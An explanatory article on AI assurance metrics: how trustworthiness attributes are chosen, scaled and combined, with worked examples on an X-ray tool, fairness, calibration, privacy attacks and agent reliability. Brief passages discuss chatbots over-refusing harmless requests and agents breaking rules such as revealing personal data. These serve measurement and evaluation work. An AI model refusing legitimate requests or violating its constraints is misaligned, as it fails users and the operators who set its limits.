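# AI assurance metrics: comparing and combining measures of trustworthiness

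## What AI assurance is and why its measures are hard to compare

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence about whether people can rely on an AI system for a stated use, and communicating the result to those who depend on it. The company that builds the system, the company that deploys it, or an outside assurance firm can do this work. The evidence includes error rates on test data, differences in those rates between groups of people, scores under deliberate attack, answers to user questionnaires, and checks on how the developers collected their data.

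Suppose a hospital is choosing between two tools that flag suspicious chest X-rays. The first misses 5% of the cases it should flag on average, but 3% for men and 7% for women. The second misses 6% for both. The first takes two seconds to answer and the second takes twenty. An assessor has graded the first supplier's records of its training data "partial" and the second supplier's "good". The hospital has to compare error rates, a gap between groups, response times and grades, which have no common unit and no set rate for converting one into another.

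Assurance grew out of software testing. *AI Red Teaming*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dates software testing back more than four decades and argues that AI evaluation belongs within it. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) reviewed work published from 1985 onwards. It found that early researchers mostly checked expert systems (programs that reason from explicit rules) and simulations, largely for defence, and that methods for data-driven AI surged only in the 2000s. *The Path to Consensus on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Freeman, Batarseh and colleagues, 2022) then described assurance as quantifying capabilities and risks along several dimensions, including data quality, security and explainability. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market.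 By June 2026, a national consortium had begun drafting a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

### Competing definitions

Batarseh and his co-authors define assurance as a process, applied at all stages of engineering, for ensuring that a system's outcomes are valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy, explainable to a layperson, ethical in context, unbiased and fair. An assessor can use this list to decide what to look for, but it omits privacy and security, and it treats "trustworthy" as one of eight items instead of the heading for the rest. The word "ensuring" is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to compare systems, because it describes a guarantee and leaves little room for finding that a system falls short by some amount.

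MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for government, defines AI assurance as "a process for discovering, assessing, and managing risk throughout the life cycle", with the aim that the system works effectively and benefits its stakeholders (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Assurance Landscape*). Managing a risk includes acting on it, so assurance in this sense covers fixing problems as well as finding them. The definition names no attributes, but *The AI Assurance Landscape* provides them separately in a map of 11 categories and 66 specific needs.

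Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, adopt a looser formula: the techniques, activities and processes that people use to evaluate and assure the expected properties of an AI system throughout its life. Whose expectations count, and which properties, the formula leaves open. Their distinction between assurance and audit is sharper. They take it from business accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements and records against the activities behind them, while assurance also examines the processes that produced the records. Applied to AI, the distinction has three parts:

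- An audit looks at what a system does, whereas assurance looks at that and at how people built and ran it.
- Auditors mostly arrive after deployment, whereas assurance runs throughout the system's life.
- An audit establishes what is wrong and which rules the system breaks, whereas assurance is meant to help the people responsible improve it.

An audit is then one large part of assurance. Kim and colleagues concede that other researchers use "audit" for the wider activity, so readers can't tell from that word alone what a report's assessors did. Their broader scope also makes measures harder to compare. Evidence about process, such as whether a team consulted the people its system affects, is usually a grade or a written judgement, which an assessor must somehow compare with error rates.

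British official wording includes communicating the result, which none of the three definitions mentions. The UK roadmap describes assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems", and *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a paper from the trade body techUK, repeats this almost word for word. According to UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes AI assurance toolkit and techniques*, earlier government guidance used "measure" to mean collecting qualitative and quantitative data on how a system functions, and "evaluate" to mean judging the implications against agreed benchmarks. For example, a miss rate of 5% is a measurement, and judging whether it is good enough is an evaluation, which requires a separate benchmark.

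The wording varies even within Britain. In November 2024 the science ministry, DSIT, wrote of measuring and communicating the risks of AI. In January 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, called assurance the process of identifying and mitigating risks before they affect businesses or the public, which is closer to MITRE's view. The wording affects how any later score should be read, because a high number is good on a scale of trustworthiness but bad on a scale of risk. American officials mostly organise the subject around test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft method for such assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and asked the public to comment on the definitions of those four terms.

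### Verification, validation and trustworthiness

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) takes its two central definitions from the international quality standard ISO 9000. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, while validation checks that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. If the hospital's supplier promised that the tool would miss no more than 6% of cases on an agreed set of images, running the tool on those images is verification. Validation means finding out whether the tool works on the hospital's own ageing scanners, with its own patients and staff, which requires knowledge of the hospital. Other buyers can therefore reuse verification results more easily than validation results.

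Other authors distinguish verification from validation differently. Batarseh and his co-authors tie verification to a single phase of development and validation to the specified requirements of the whole system, with no mention of the user's situation. They also treat testing as a broader term that covers both. NIST defines testing more narrowly, as a strictly specified, repeatable procedure for determining a measurable characteristic, and treats it as only one of many ways of evaluating. Two suppliers who both say they validated their product may therefore have done quite different things.

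Trust is an attitude people hold towards a system, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the French research programme Confiance.ai, follows earlier literature in describing trust as the intention to accept vulnerability because one expects the other party to behave well. It adopts an international standard's description of trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". People can trust a system that does not deserve it or distrust one that does. A survey in which doctors report confidence in the X-ray tool therefore measures trust, and it is weak evidence of trustworthiness unless the doctors could find out when the tool was wrong.

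*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) instead defines trustworthiness as a validated and verified claim of responsible use. Such a claim either passes or fails, which suits a checklist, but comparing systems requires a property that can vary by degree, as an ability can. For comparison, it is therefore more useful to define trustworthiness as the degree to which someone can show that a system meets the justified expectations of the people it affects.

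In AI assurance, trustworthiness has attributes such as fairness, robustness and privacy. A measure, or metric, is a defined procedure that yields a number or a category for one attribute. For example, the difference between a system's miss rates for men and women is a measure of fairness.

Engineers in older safety-critical fields depended less on such indirect measures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which engineers consider infeasible for AI and machine learning. In its outline, NIST likewise warns that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is generally infeasible for large models, and that evaluations often reveal tendencies or likelihoods instead of certainties. When nobody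 can fully explain a component, engineers have to rely more on samples of its behaviour as evidence.

### The four kinds of scale

How a measure's values may be used depends on its type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in 1946.

| Scale | What the values convey | An AI example | Permitted arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Membership of a category, with no order | Type of failure: missed case, false alarm, no answer | Counting, proportions, the most common category |
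| Ordinal | Order, with unknown distances | Documentation grade: poor, partial, good | The above, plus ranking and the median |
| Interval | Equal distances, with an arbitrary zero | Chatbot rating computed from users' head-to-head votes | The above, plus differences and the mean |
| Ratio | Equal distances and a true zero | Response time in seconds | The above, plus ratios |

Assessors most often break these rules by coding ordinal grades as numbers and averaging them. For example, one supplier might have two "partial" grades, while a rival has one "poor" and one "good". If poor, partial and good are coded as 1, 2 and 3, the suppliers tie at 2. But the grades only give an order, so 1, 2 and 10 would be equally valid, and the rival would then win by 5.5 to 2. With 1, 5 and 6, the rival would lose by 3.5 to 5. The winner depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, even though the evidence is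 the same each time.

Chatbot ratings form an interval scale, so equal differences between ratings have the same meaning anywhere on the scale. The formula, also used in chess, predicts that users will prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time, whether the two ratings are 1,100 and 1,000 or 1,500 and 1,400. Calling a model rated 1,400 "twice as good" as one rated 700 would still be meaningless, because adding 1,000 to every rating would change the ratio without changing any prediction.

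Even ratio scales, which permit the most arithmetic, do not make two measures comparable. Dividing a response time by an error rate is legitimate, but the result is of no use to the hospital. Removing the units does not help either. A five-point gap in accuracy between men and women and a five-point fall in accuracy under attack are both 0.05, but the first concerns fairness and the second security, and no arithmetic shows that they are equally bad. Measures are commensurable when their values are on the same scale and have the same meaning. Mattioli and colleagues compare combining attributes that are not commensurable to combining oranges and apples. They require that an assessor be able to compare any value of one attribute with any value of any other.

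### Whether trustworthiness can be measured at all

Specialists in measurement raise a deeper objection, that trustworthiness cannot strictly be measured at all. Mattioli and colleagues write that measurement, in the strict sense, concerns a physical property, such as length, that one can compare with a reference quantity of the same kind. Trustworthiness has no such reference. Bhandari's *Do we need a new paradigm when measuring the trustworthiness of AI?* describes how ordinary measurement relies on an institute in each country that maintains national standards and links them to the international system of units, with a stated uncertainty. This lets a laboratory trace the reading on its balance back to the kilogram, but there is no equivalent standard for a fairness score.

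Mattioli and colleagues accept the objection but argue that an assessor can still place each attribute on a scale of some kind. Where an attribute such as usability rests on human judgement, they say, the assessor needs a rigorous procedure for handling the subjectivity. This seems right, because the strict definition would also exclude exam marks and indices of consumer confidence, which people use sensibly every day. But the objection does rule out treating an overall trust score as a discovered quantity, like mass. In Mattioli and colleagues' approach, the common scale represents a stakeholder's preferences, so two stakeholders with different preferences can give the same system different scores without either being mistaken.

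Some practices from metrology, the science of measurement, still apply to AI assurance, such as stating how uncertain a result is. If a tool misses 20 of 1,000 cases drawn at random, its observed miss rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 3.1%. A second tool with an observed miss rate of 2.5% on a similar sample may be no worse. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* says that the aims of the new centre, which opened in November 2026, include methods for defining what an assessment measures and for quantifying uncertainty.

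### Who compares, and for what decision

An engineer choosing between two designs can run both on the same data and inspect their internals. The engineer usually has to decide whether a gain in one attribute justifies a loss in another, and so needs to know which design is better on each attribute and by how much.

Buckley reports that most operators of critical infrastructure buy their AI instead of building it. This makes procurement a useful checkpoint, and evidence that several buyers can reuse would save both buyers and suppliers money. For now, buyers get little help choosing metrics. In March 2026, Hoffmann wrote in *Getting the Measure of AI* that organisations want to adopt AI but are unclear about how to evaluate it and which metrics to choose. They also cannot assume that the tools on the market use sound metrics. The UK roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many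 as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. If products differ in price, a simple ranking is not enough, because the buyer needs to know how much better the better product is.

A regulator who sets a minimum compares each product with a fixed threshold rather than with other products, because the best of three unsafe products is still unsafe. The threshold has to mean the same thing in every laboratory and every year. This is hard to achieve for AI because, as NIST's outline notes, results are tied to when the evaluation took place, since surroundings change and some systems keep learning after release.

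Every comparison involves the same steps, and a mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones. The hospital would first choose the attributes that matter for its use, perhaps missed cases, fairness, speed and documentation. It would then choose a measure for each and put the measures on one scale, which means deciding what miss rate would be fully satisfactory and what rate would be unacceptable. Next it would combine the scaled values or, if a single number would hide too much, keep them separate in a structured argument. (Confiance.ai's four-step procedure stops at about this point.) The hospital would still have to check whether its preferred tool stays ahead when the weights and scales change within reason. Finally, it should report both the result and the choices behind it, so that a hospital with different patients can redo the comparison with its own choices.

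## Choosing the attributes and arranging them

Before the hospital can compare its two X-ray tools, it must decide what makes such a tool trustworthy. It can start from the lists of attributes that standards bodies, expert groups and research programmes have published. These lists have much in common, but they leave out different things and often use the same words differently.

### Three published lists

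NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of version 1.0 of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, and relates accountability and transparency to all the other characteristics. NIST (2026) has since published a draft successor to the framework for comment, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0.

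The EU's list comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019) states that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The group turned these aims into seven requirements.

The Confiance.ai programme works on safety-critical systems, such as those in aircraft and hospitals. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, 2024) presents the programme's six macro-attributes, each of which summarises several narrower attributes. The programme drew on the EU requirements, but its macro-attributes look quite different from them. In the table below, a dash means a list has no heading for the subject.

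| Subject | NIST | EU expert group | Confiance.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety | Operability |
| Unusual conditions | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | Robustness |
| Accidents and attacks | Safe; secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | Dependability |
| Understanding the system | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent | Transparency | Explainability and interpretability |
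| Human control | – | Human agency and oversight | Human control |
| Quality of data | – | Privacy and data governance | Data, information and knowledge quality |
| Personal data | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | – |
| Equal treatment | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | – |
| Answering for outcomes | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | – |
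| Society and environment | – | Societal and environmental well-being | – |

A framework can cover a subject without giving it a heading. NIST discusses human intervention under safety, and Awadid and colleagues discuss privacy and fairness together with human oversight. But people tend to score only what has a heading, so if the hospital adopted the six macro-attributes as its checklist, it could easily overlook the first tool's gap between men and women.

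The hospital doesn't need every heading either. NIST says that its seven characteristics rarely all apply in every setting and that their importance varies. It is now developing a profile for critical infrastructure, which adapts the general list to one kind of use and should help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require.

### One word with several meanings, several words with one

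Some words on these lists have more than one technical meaning. In classification, precision is the share of positive results that are correct, so a tool that flags 100 images, 80 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.8. In metrology, precision is how close repeated measurements are to one another, so a tool that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly precise. Awadid and colleagues use both meanings in their discussion of operability. They also note that accuracy commonly means closeness to a known value, which the international standards body ISO calls "trueness". ISO uses "accuracy" only for trueness and precision combined.

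Robustness causes more trouble, because suppliers often advertise it. NIST defines it as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances" and treats "generalizability" as another name for it. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), written for the European Defence Agency, requires the same "under any circumstances". Awadid and colleagues report a distinction between robustness, which concerns abnormal inputs and operating conditions, and stability, which concerns small, bounded disturbances. Other engineers call these global and local robustness. A supplier might therefore call its tool robust after showing that slightly brighter images don't change its answers, while the hospital takes "robust" to mean that the tool can cope with an unfamiliar scanner.

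Conversely, one attribute can look like two when it has two names or two formulas. "Fidelity" and "faithfulness" both describe how accurately an explanation reflects what a model does. Awadid and colleagues calculate availability as the time a system is working divided by the total time, while the TAID Working Group divides the average time to failure by the sum of that time and the average time to recovery. If a system runs for 99 hours between failures and takes one hour to recover, both formulas give 99%.

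Authors also disagree about which words are synonyms. NIST separates explainability, which concerns how a system reached a decision, from interpretability, which concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. The TAID Working Group defines interpretability as "comprehensibility, explainability, or understandability", yet lists explainability as a separate property. Matching names is unreliable, so an assessor who combines lists should compare the definitions and the proposed tests.

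### The Confiance.ai procedure and its tree

Mattioli and colleagues set out a procedure with four steps:

1. Arrange the attributes in a tree.
2. Find a numerical evaluation for each attribute at the ends of the branches.
3. Make the values commensurable by converting them to a scale from 0, where the property is absent, to 1, where the system fully satisfies the criterion. (The conversion uses value functions.)
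4. Choose a method of aggregation that reflects the trade-offs stakeholders accept, such as a weighted sum or the more flexible Choquet integral.

The first step is the most developed, and the later ones depend on it. The fourth step was described as work in progress in 2023.

The root of the tree is the overall evaluation. The macro-attributes below it have no measure of their own and get their values from the attributes beneath them. The leaf attributes at the ends are ones an assessor can evaluate directly. Awadid and colleagues require each leaf to have a "clear and actionable observable", which can be a metric or an expected proof, such as a document.

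For example, assessors cannot measure explainability directly, so Awadid and colleagues split it into narrower properties. These include how easily experts can understand the system's workings, how accurately its explanations reflect its behaviour, and how much the explanations help people make decisions. An assessor can test accuracy by comparing the explanations with the model's outputs, and can ask users whether the explanations help. Splitting can stop once every property at the lowest level has a test of this kind.

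Each attribute in a tree has only one parent, so an attribute that fits under two branches has to be placed under one of them. The 2023 tree had four main branches: technology, interaction, ethics, and intermediaries such as certification bodies. Explainability could belong under ethics, because people affected by a decision may be owed reasons, or under interaction, because users need to understand the output. Mattioli and colleagues admit that the programme made "an arbitrary choice", and they put explainability under interaction in their text.

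The branch in which an attribute is placed can affect the total score. Suppose that the four branches have equal weights, and that the attributes within each branch do too. Interaction contains usability, explainability and interpretability, so explainability accounts for a third of a quarter, or 8.3%, of the total. Ethics contains legality, fairness, accountability, environmental impact and privacy. If explainability moved there, its share would halve to a sixth of a quarter, or 4.2%, although nobody had decided that it mattered less. An assessor can avoid this by setting each attribute's share of the total directly, or can at least check what the shares are.

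### Why attributes need an operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which a system should work. The idea comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer might restrict a feature to motorways in daylight. For the X-ray tool, the domain might be frontal images of adults, taken on specified scanner models, with a radiologist on duty.

Many attributes have no definite value until someone states these conditions. NIST's definition of reliability refers to "given conditions" and its definition of safety to "defined conditions", but a general framework cannot specify what they are. Suppose that the first X-ray tool misses 5% of suspicious images from fixed scanners and 20% from portable ones, while the second misses 6% from both. The first tool is better if all the images come from fixed scanners, but if a tenth of the suspicious images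 come from portable ones, its miss rate rises to 6.5% and the second tool is better.

The domain also determines which attribute a failure counts against. The TAID Working Group defines correctness as a model maintaining its performance under all nominal conditions within the domain. Errors on images from portable scanners therefore make the tool less correct if the domain includes those scanners. Otherwise, they may bear on robustness or show that the hospital used the tool where it shouldn't have.

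Awadid and colleagues argue that attributes can be assessed only if the domain is clearly defined, and complain that many AI prototypes lack such a definition. Some developers equate the domain with whatever their training data cover. This is circular, because the TAID Working Group defines a dataset's completeness as how well it covers the domain. Even a dataset with no images of women would then count as complete. The domain has to come from the intended use, so that comparing the data with the domain can reveal gaps.

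Awadid and colleagues note that a written domain does not supply all the details for test scenarios, robustness metrics and monitoring, although engineers often expect it to. The hospital, for example, would still have to decide how many portable-scanner images to test.

### How overlapping definitions count evidence twice

Double counting happens when the same evidence enters an overall score through more than one attribute. NIST acknowledges that security in its list includes resilience, and that resilience relates to robustness, which appears under validity and reliability. Such overlaps do little harm in a list of things to think about, but they matter when someone scores the attributes and adds up the scores.

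An assessor who scored every property the TAID Working Group defines would run into this problem. The group proposes five tests of reliability, one of which is robustness to deliberately altered inputs. It also lists robustness as a separate property, and suggests measuring it partly by simulating attacks. Its factors for a transparency score include explanations, interpretability and an analysis of bias, all of which also have their own entries.

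Suppose an assessor gives equal weights to reliability, robustness and explainability, scores reliability as the average of the five tests, and uses the attack test alone for robustness. The attack test then carries 40% of the total instead of the intended third. Consider two systems with these results:

| | Attack test | Average of the other four reliability tests | Explainability | Total with double counting | Total without it |
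|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.753 | 0.733 |
| System B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.750 |

System A wins only because the attack test counts twice. Removing that test from reliability reverses the order.

A published scoring scheme has the same weakness. Batarseh and colleagues scored papers about assurance methods, rather than AI systems, by giving up to one point for each of ten features:

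- a focus on the inner workings of AI
- a formal description of the method
- declared successful results
- a dataset for testing
- applicability to large systems
- declared success
- no obvious limitations
- applicability to other AI systems
- a real-world application
- a comparison with other methods.

The third and sixth features are hard to tell apart. A paper earns the point for "declared successful results" if its authors declare success and present success rates, and the point for "declared success" if they say that their method achieved an assured AI system. In the survey's appendix, 119 of 244 entries earned both points, 100 earned neither, and only 25 earned one without the other. This overlap alone would not prove double counting, since distinct qualities can occur together, but the two definitions are also nearly the same, and both rely on what the authors declare.

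The duplication between the two success criteria affects the ranking. A 2020 paper by Payrovnaziri and colleagues received every point except these two and scored 8 out of 10. A 2020 paper by Anderson and colleagues lost only the point for having no obvious limitations and scored 9. If the two success criteria were merged, both papers would score 8 out of 9.

The scheme also makes one of the survey's conclusions less informative than it seems. Batarseh and his co-authors observe that the methods that scored 8 to 10 had undergone extensive theoretical and practical experimentation. But the scheme gives points for results, datasets and real-world applications, so methods with more experimental work were always likely to score highest.

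### Tests for a sound list

A list of attributes is complete if it covers every justified expectation that could change the decision. The hospital could write down the ways an X-ray tool might fail a patient, a radiologist or the hospital itself, and check that each falls under an attribute. Published lists can help to find gaps. *Towards a Better Understanding of Evaluating Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (Kemmerzell, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) derives common dimensions of trustworthiness from existing evaluation frameworks. These are a reasonable start, but an expectation that appears in only one framework, such as environmental well-being in the table above, may still matter for a particular use.

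An assessor can check for overlap by asking which attributes each piece of evidence would change. Evidence that would change more than one usually belongs under just one of them. The exception is an event that does two kinds of harm, such as an attack that both alters diagnoses and exposes patients' records. The assessor can fairly count both harms if wrong diagnoses are measured under safety and exposed records under privacy.

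Every leaf must also be assessable, meaning that someone could gather evidence that would raise or lower its value. The TAID Working Group gives "None" as the metric for several properties, including sustainability, autonomy and sovereignty. It gives a metric for robustness, but no one could show that a system meets its definition, because no set of tests covers "any circumstances". Deleting such attributes would make the list less complete, so it is better to narrow the definition, specify a document or expert judgement as the expected evidence, or describe the attribute in words beside the score.

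Finally, the people affected by the system should agree to the list of attributes and their definitions. Mattioli and colleagues require a grouping that makes sense to stakeholders, and NIST warns that a developer may see the characteristics differently from the organisation that deploys the system. For the X-ray tool, radiologists might care most about false alarms that waste their time, and patients about missed cases. The list should include both, even if the two groups would weight them differently.

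The hospital cannot get this agreement from a published framework. The European Commission's guidelines drew on more than 500 comments, but those comments were about AI in general. Published lists can also change for reasons unrelated to a buyer's needs. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A hospital that requires "the NIST characteristics" in a contract should therefore name the version and write out the definitions that its own staff and patients accepted.

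## Choosing a measure for each attribute

Once the hospital has agreed on its attributes, it needs at least one measure for each. The table lists common choices.

| Attribute | Measure | Unit or range | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | Accuracy | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Correct results | F1 score | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Calibrated confidence | Expected calibration error | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Robustness | Mean corruption error | Ratio to a baseline system | 0 |
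| Fairness | Difference in true-positive rates | Percentage points | 0 |
| Privacy | Success of membership-inference attacks | 0 to 1 | 0.5 (guessing) |
| Privacy | Epsilon | 0 upwards, no unit | 0 |
| Explainability | Neighbourhood fidelity | Squared units of the model's output | 0 |

A high value is good on the first two measures and bad on most of the others, so a number is easy to misread without its definition.

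### Correctness and confidence

Suppose the first X-ray tool reads 1,000 images, of which 100 are suspicious. It flags 95 of these (true positives, TP) and misses 5 (false negatives, FN). It also raises 45 false alarms (false positives, FP) and correctly passes the other 855 images (true negatives, TN). Awadid and colleagues give the standard formulas:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all images = 950/1,000 = 0.95
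- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 95/140 = 0.68
- Recall, or the true-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN) = 95/100 = 0.95
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.79

The miss rate is 1 minus recall, or 5%. Accuracy is a poor guide when suspicious images are rare. A tool that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.90 here, but its recall and F1 score would be 0. F1 gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight, so a hospital that considers missed disease much worse should look at the miss rate directly.

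Many tools also report how confident they are. To check this confidence, an assessor can sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

For example, suppose a tool makes 60 predictions with an average confidence of 90% and gets 80% of them right, then makes 40 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 65% right. With each group in its own bin, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. If the assessor puts all 100 predictions in one bin, the average confidence is 78% and the share correct is 74%, so the ECE falls to 0.04. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes how opposite errors within a bin cancel out in this way.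 To reduce the problem, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises with confidence from bin to bin.

A low ECE can also be misleading when a model is very accurate, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out. A model that is right 98% of the time and always 99% confident has an ECE of 0.01, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the 2% of answers that are wrong from the rest. Accuracy can't replace a calibration measure, though. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks had become worse calibrated even as their classification errors fell.

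### Robustness, fairness and privacy

An assessor can measure robustness by disturbing the inputs increasingly severely and recording the errors. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) does this for image classifiers. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), sets out the score. For each of 15 kinds of disturbance, such as random noise, the assessor adds up a network's error rates at five levels of severity and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The average of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error.

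A network can score well on corruption error simply by making fewer errors on clean images. Suppose a disturbance raises AlexNet's average error from 40% to 60%, and a newer network's from 10% to 30%. The newer network's corruption error is 30/60, or 0.5, although both networks' error rose by 20 points. A relative version subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing, which gives 1. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative robustness between AlexNet and the later ResNet networks. Their benchmark covers common disturbances, so a good score is not evidence that a system would withstand a deliberate attack.

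A common measure of fairness is the difference between two groups' true-positive rates. The first X-ray tool catches 97% of suspicious images from men and 93% from women, a difference of 4 percentage points. A tool that caught only half the suspicious images from each group would have a perfect difference of 0, so the assessor should also report both rates.

Some assessors report a ratio instead, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that even this seemingly harmless choice can matter. The ratio of the tool's true-positive rates is 0.96, which looks nearly equal, but the ratio of its miss rates is 2.3, because it misses women's cases more than twice as often. Equal true-positive rates always mean equal miss rates, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes, but when the rates are unequal, the two ratios can give very different impressions.

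Privacy measures often concern what a model reveals about its training data. In a membership-inference attack, someone tries to determine whether a particular record, such as one patient's X-ray, was in that data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports two measures of an attack's success. The first is the chance that the attack rates a random training record as more likely to be in the training data than a random outside record, which is 0.5 for guessing. The second is the share of training records the attack correctly identifies when it also wrongly flags 10% of outside records. The second measure is useful because an attack that barely beats guessing on average may still reliably expose a few patients.

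A failed attack is weak evidence of privacy, since a stronger one might have succeeded. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains that strong attacks usually require training many reference models, so earlier researchers used weaker attacks on language models or kept to small models and datasets. Hayes and colleagues scaled up a strong attack to models with as many as 1 billion parameters.

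Differential privacy provides a guarantee that holds whatever the attack. The developer adds randomness so that including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. A lower epsilon (ε) means more privacy. The factor is about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and 22,000 when it is 10, which is almost no guarantee. If epsilon is 1 and δ is 0, an attack that wrongly flags 10% of records outside the training data can correctly flag at most 27% of the records in it.

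### Fidelity of explanations

The choice of fidelity measure depends on the kind of explanation. Some explanations are simple models, g, that stand in for the real model, f. To measure their neighbourhood fidelity, Awadid and colleagues vary an input slightly and average the squared difference between the two models' outputs, (g(x′) − f(x′))². Lower values are better. For explanations that pick out important words, they describe a measure in which the assessor removes those words and records how far the model's predicted probability falls, with a larger fall indicating higher fidelity.

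Measures of explanation faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this partly to what an explanation claims about the model. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with a high income or large savings. An applicant has both, and the explanation gives income as the reason for approval. If the assessor removes the income, the model still approves the loan, so the explanation fails a test of whether income was necessary. If the assessor keeps the income and removes everything else, the model also approves the loan, so the explanation passes a test of whether income was sufficient. The assessor has to decide whether the explanation was meant to give a necessary or a sufficient reason.

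### Measures for language models and agents

Assessors of chatbots often measure the harmful-response rate, which is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, and the refusal rate, which is the share of requests that the model declines. A high refusal rate is good for harmful requests and bad for harmless ones. A model that refused everything would have a harmful-response rate of 0 but be useless, so an assessor should report the harmful-response rate together with the refusal rate for harmless requests.

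The number of attempts matters too. If a harmful request succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

AI agents carry out tasks as well as answering questions, so their assessors also count rule violations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes several measures that run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best value:

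- **Consistency:** the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs in which the agent completes a task.
- **Robustness to faults:** accuracy when faults occur divided by accuracy under normal conditions, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Compliance:** the share of tasks in which the agent violates no constraint, such as a ban on revealing personal data.
- **Harm:** 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with violations, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

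Some of these scores are misleading on their own. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score of 1. An agent can also break rules 500 times as often as another and still get a better harm score. With one high-severity violation in 1,000 tasks, an agent scores 0.999 for compliance but 0 for harm, while an agent with 500 low-severity violations in 1,000 tasks scores 0.5 for compliance and 0.75 for harm.

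### When fairness measures conflict

Sometimes a system cannot reach the best value on every measure of an attribute at once. The best-known case concerns the fairness of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared false-positive rates and reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, compared precision and replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

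Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, because the following relation holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags. The base rate, p, is the share of the group with the outcome, PPV is precision, and FNR is the miss rate. Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in two groups with base rates of 50% and 20%:

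| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (80% of those with the outcome) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags (of which 80% are correct) | 500 | 200 |
| False flags | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

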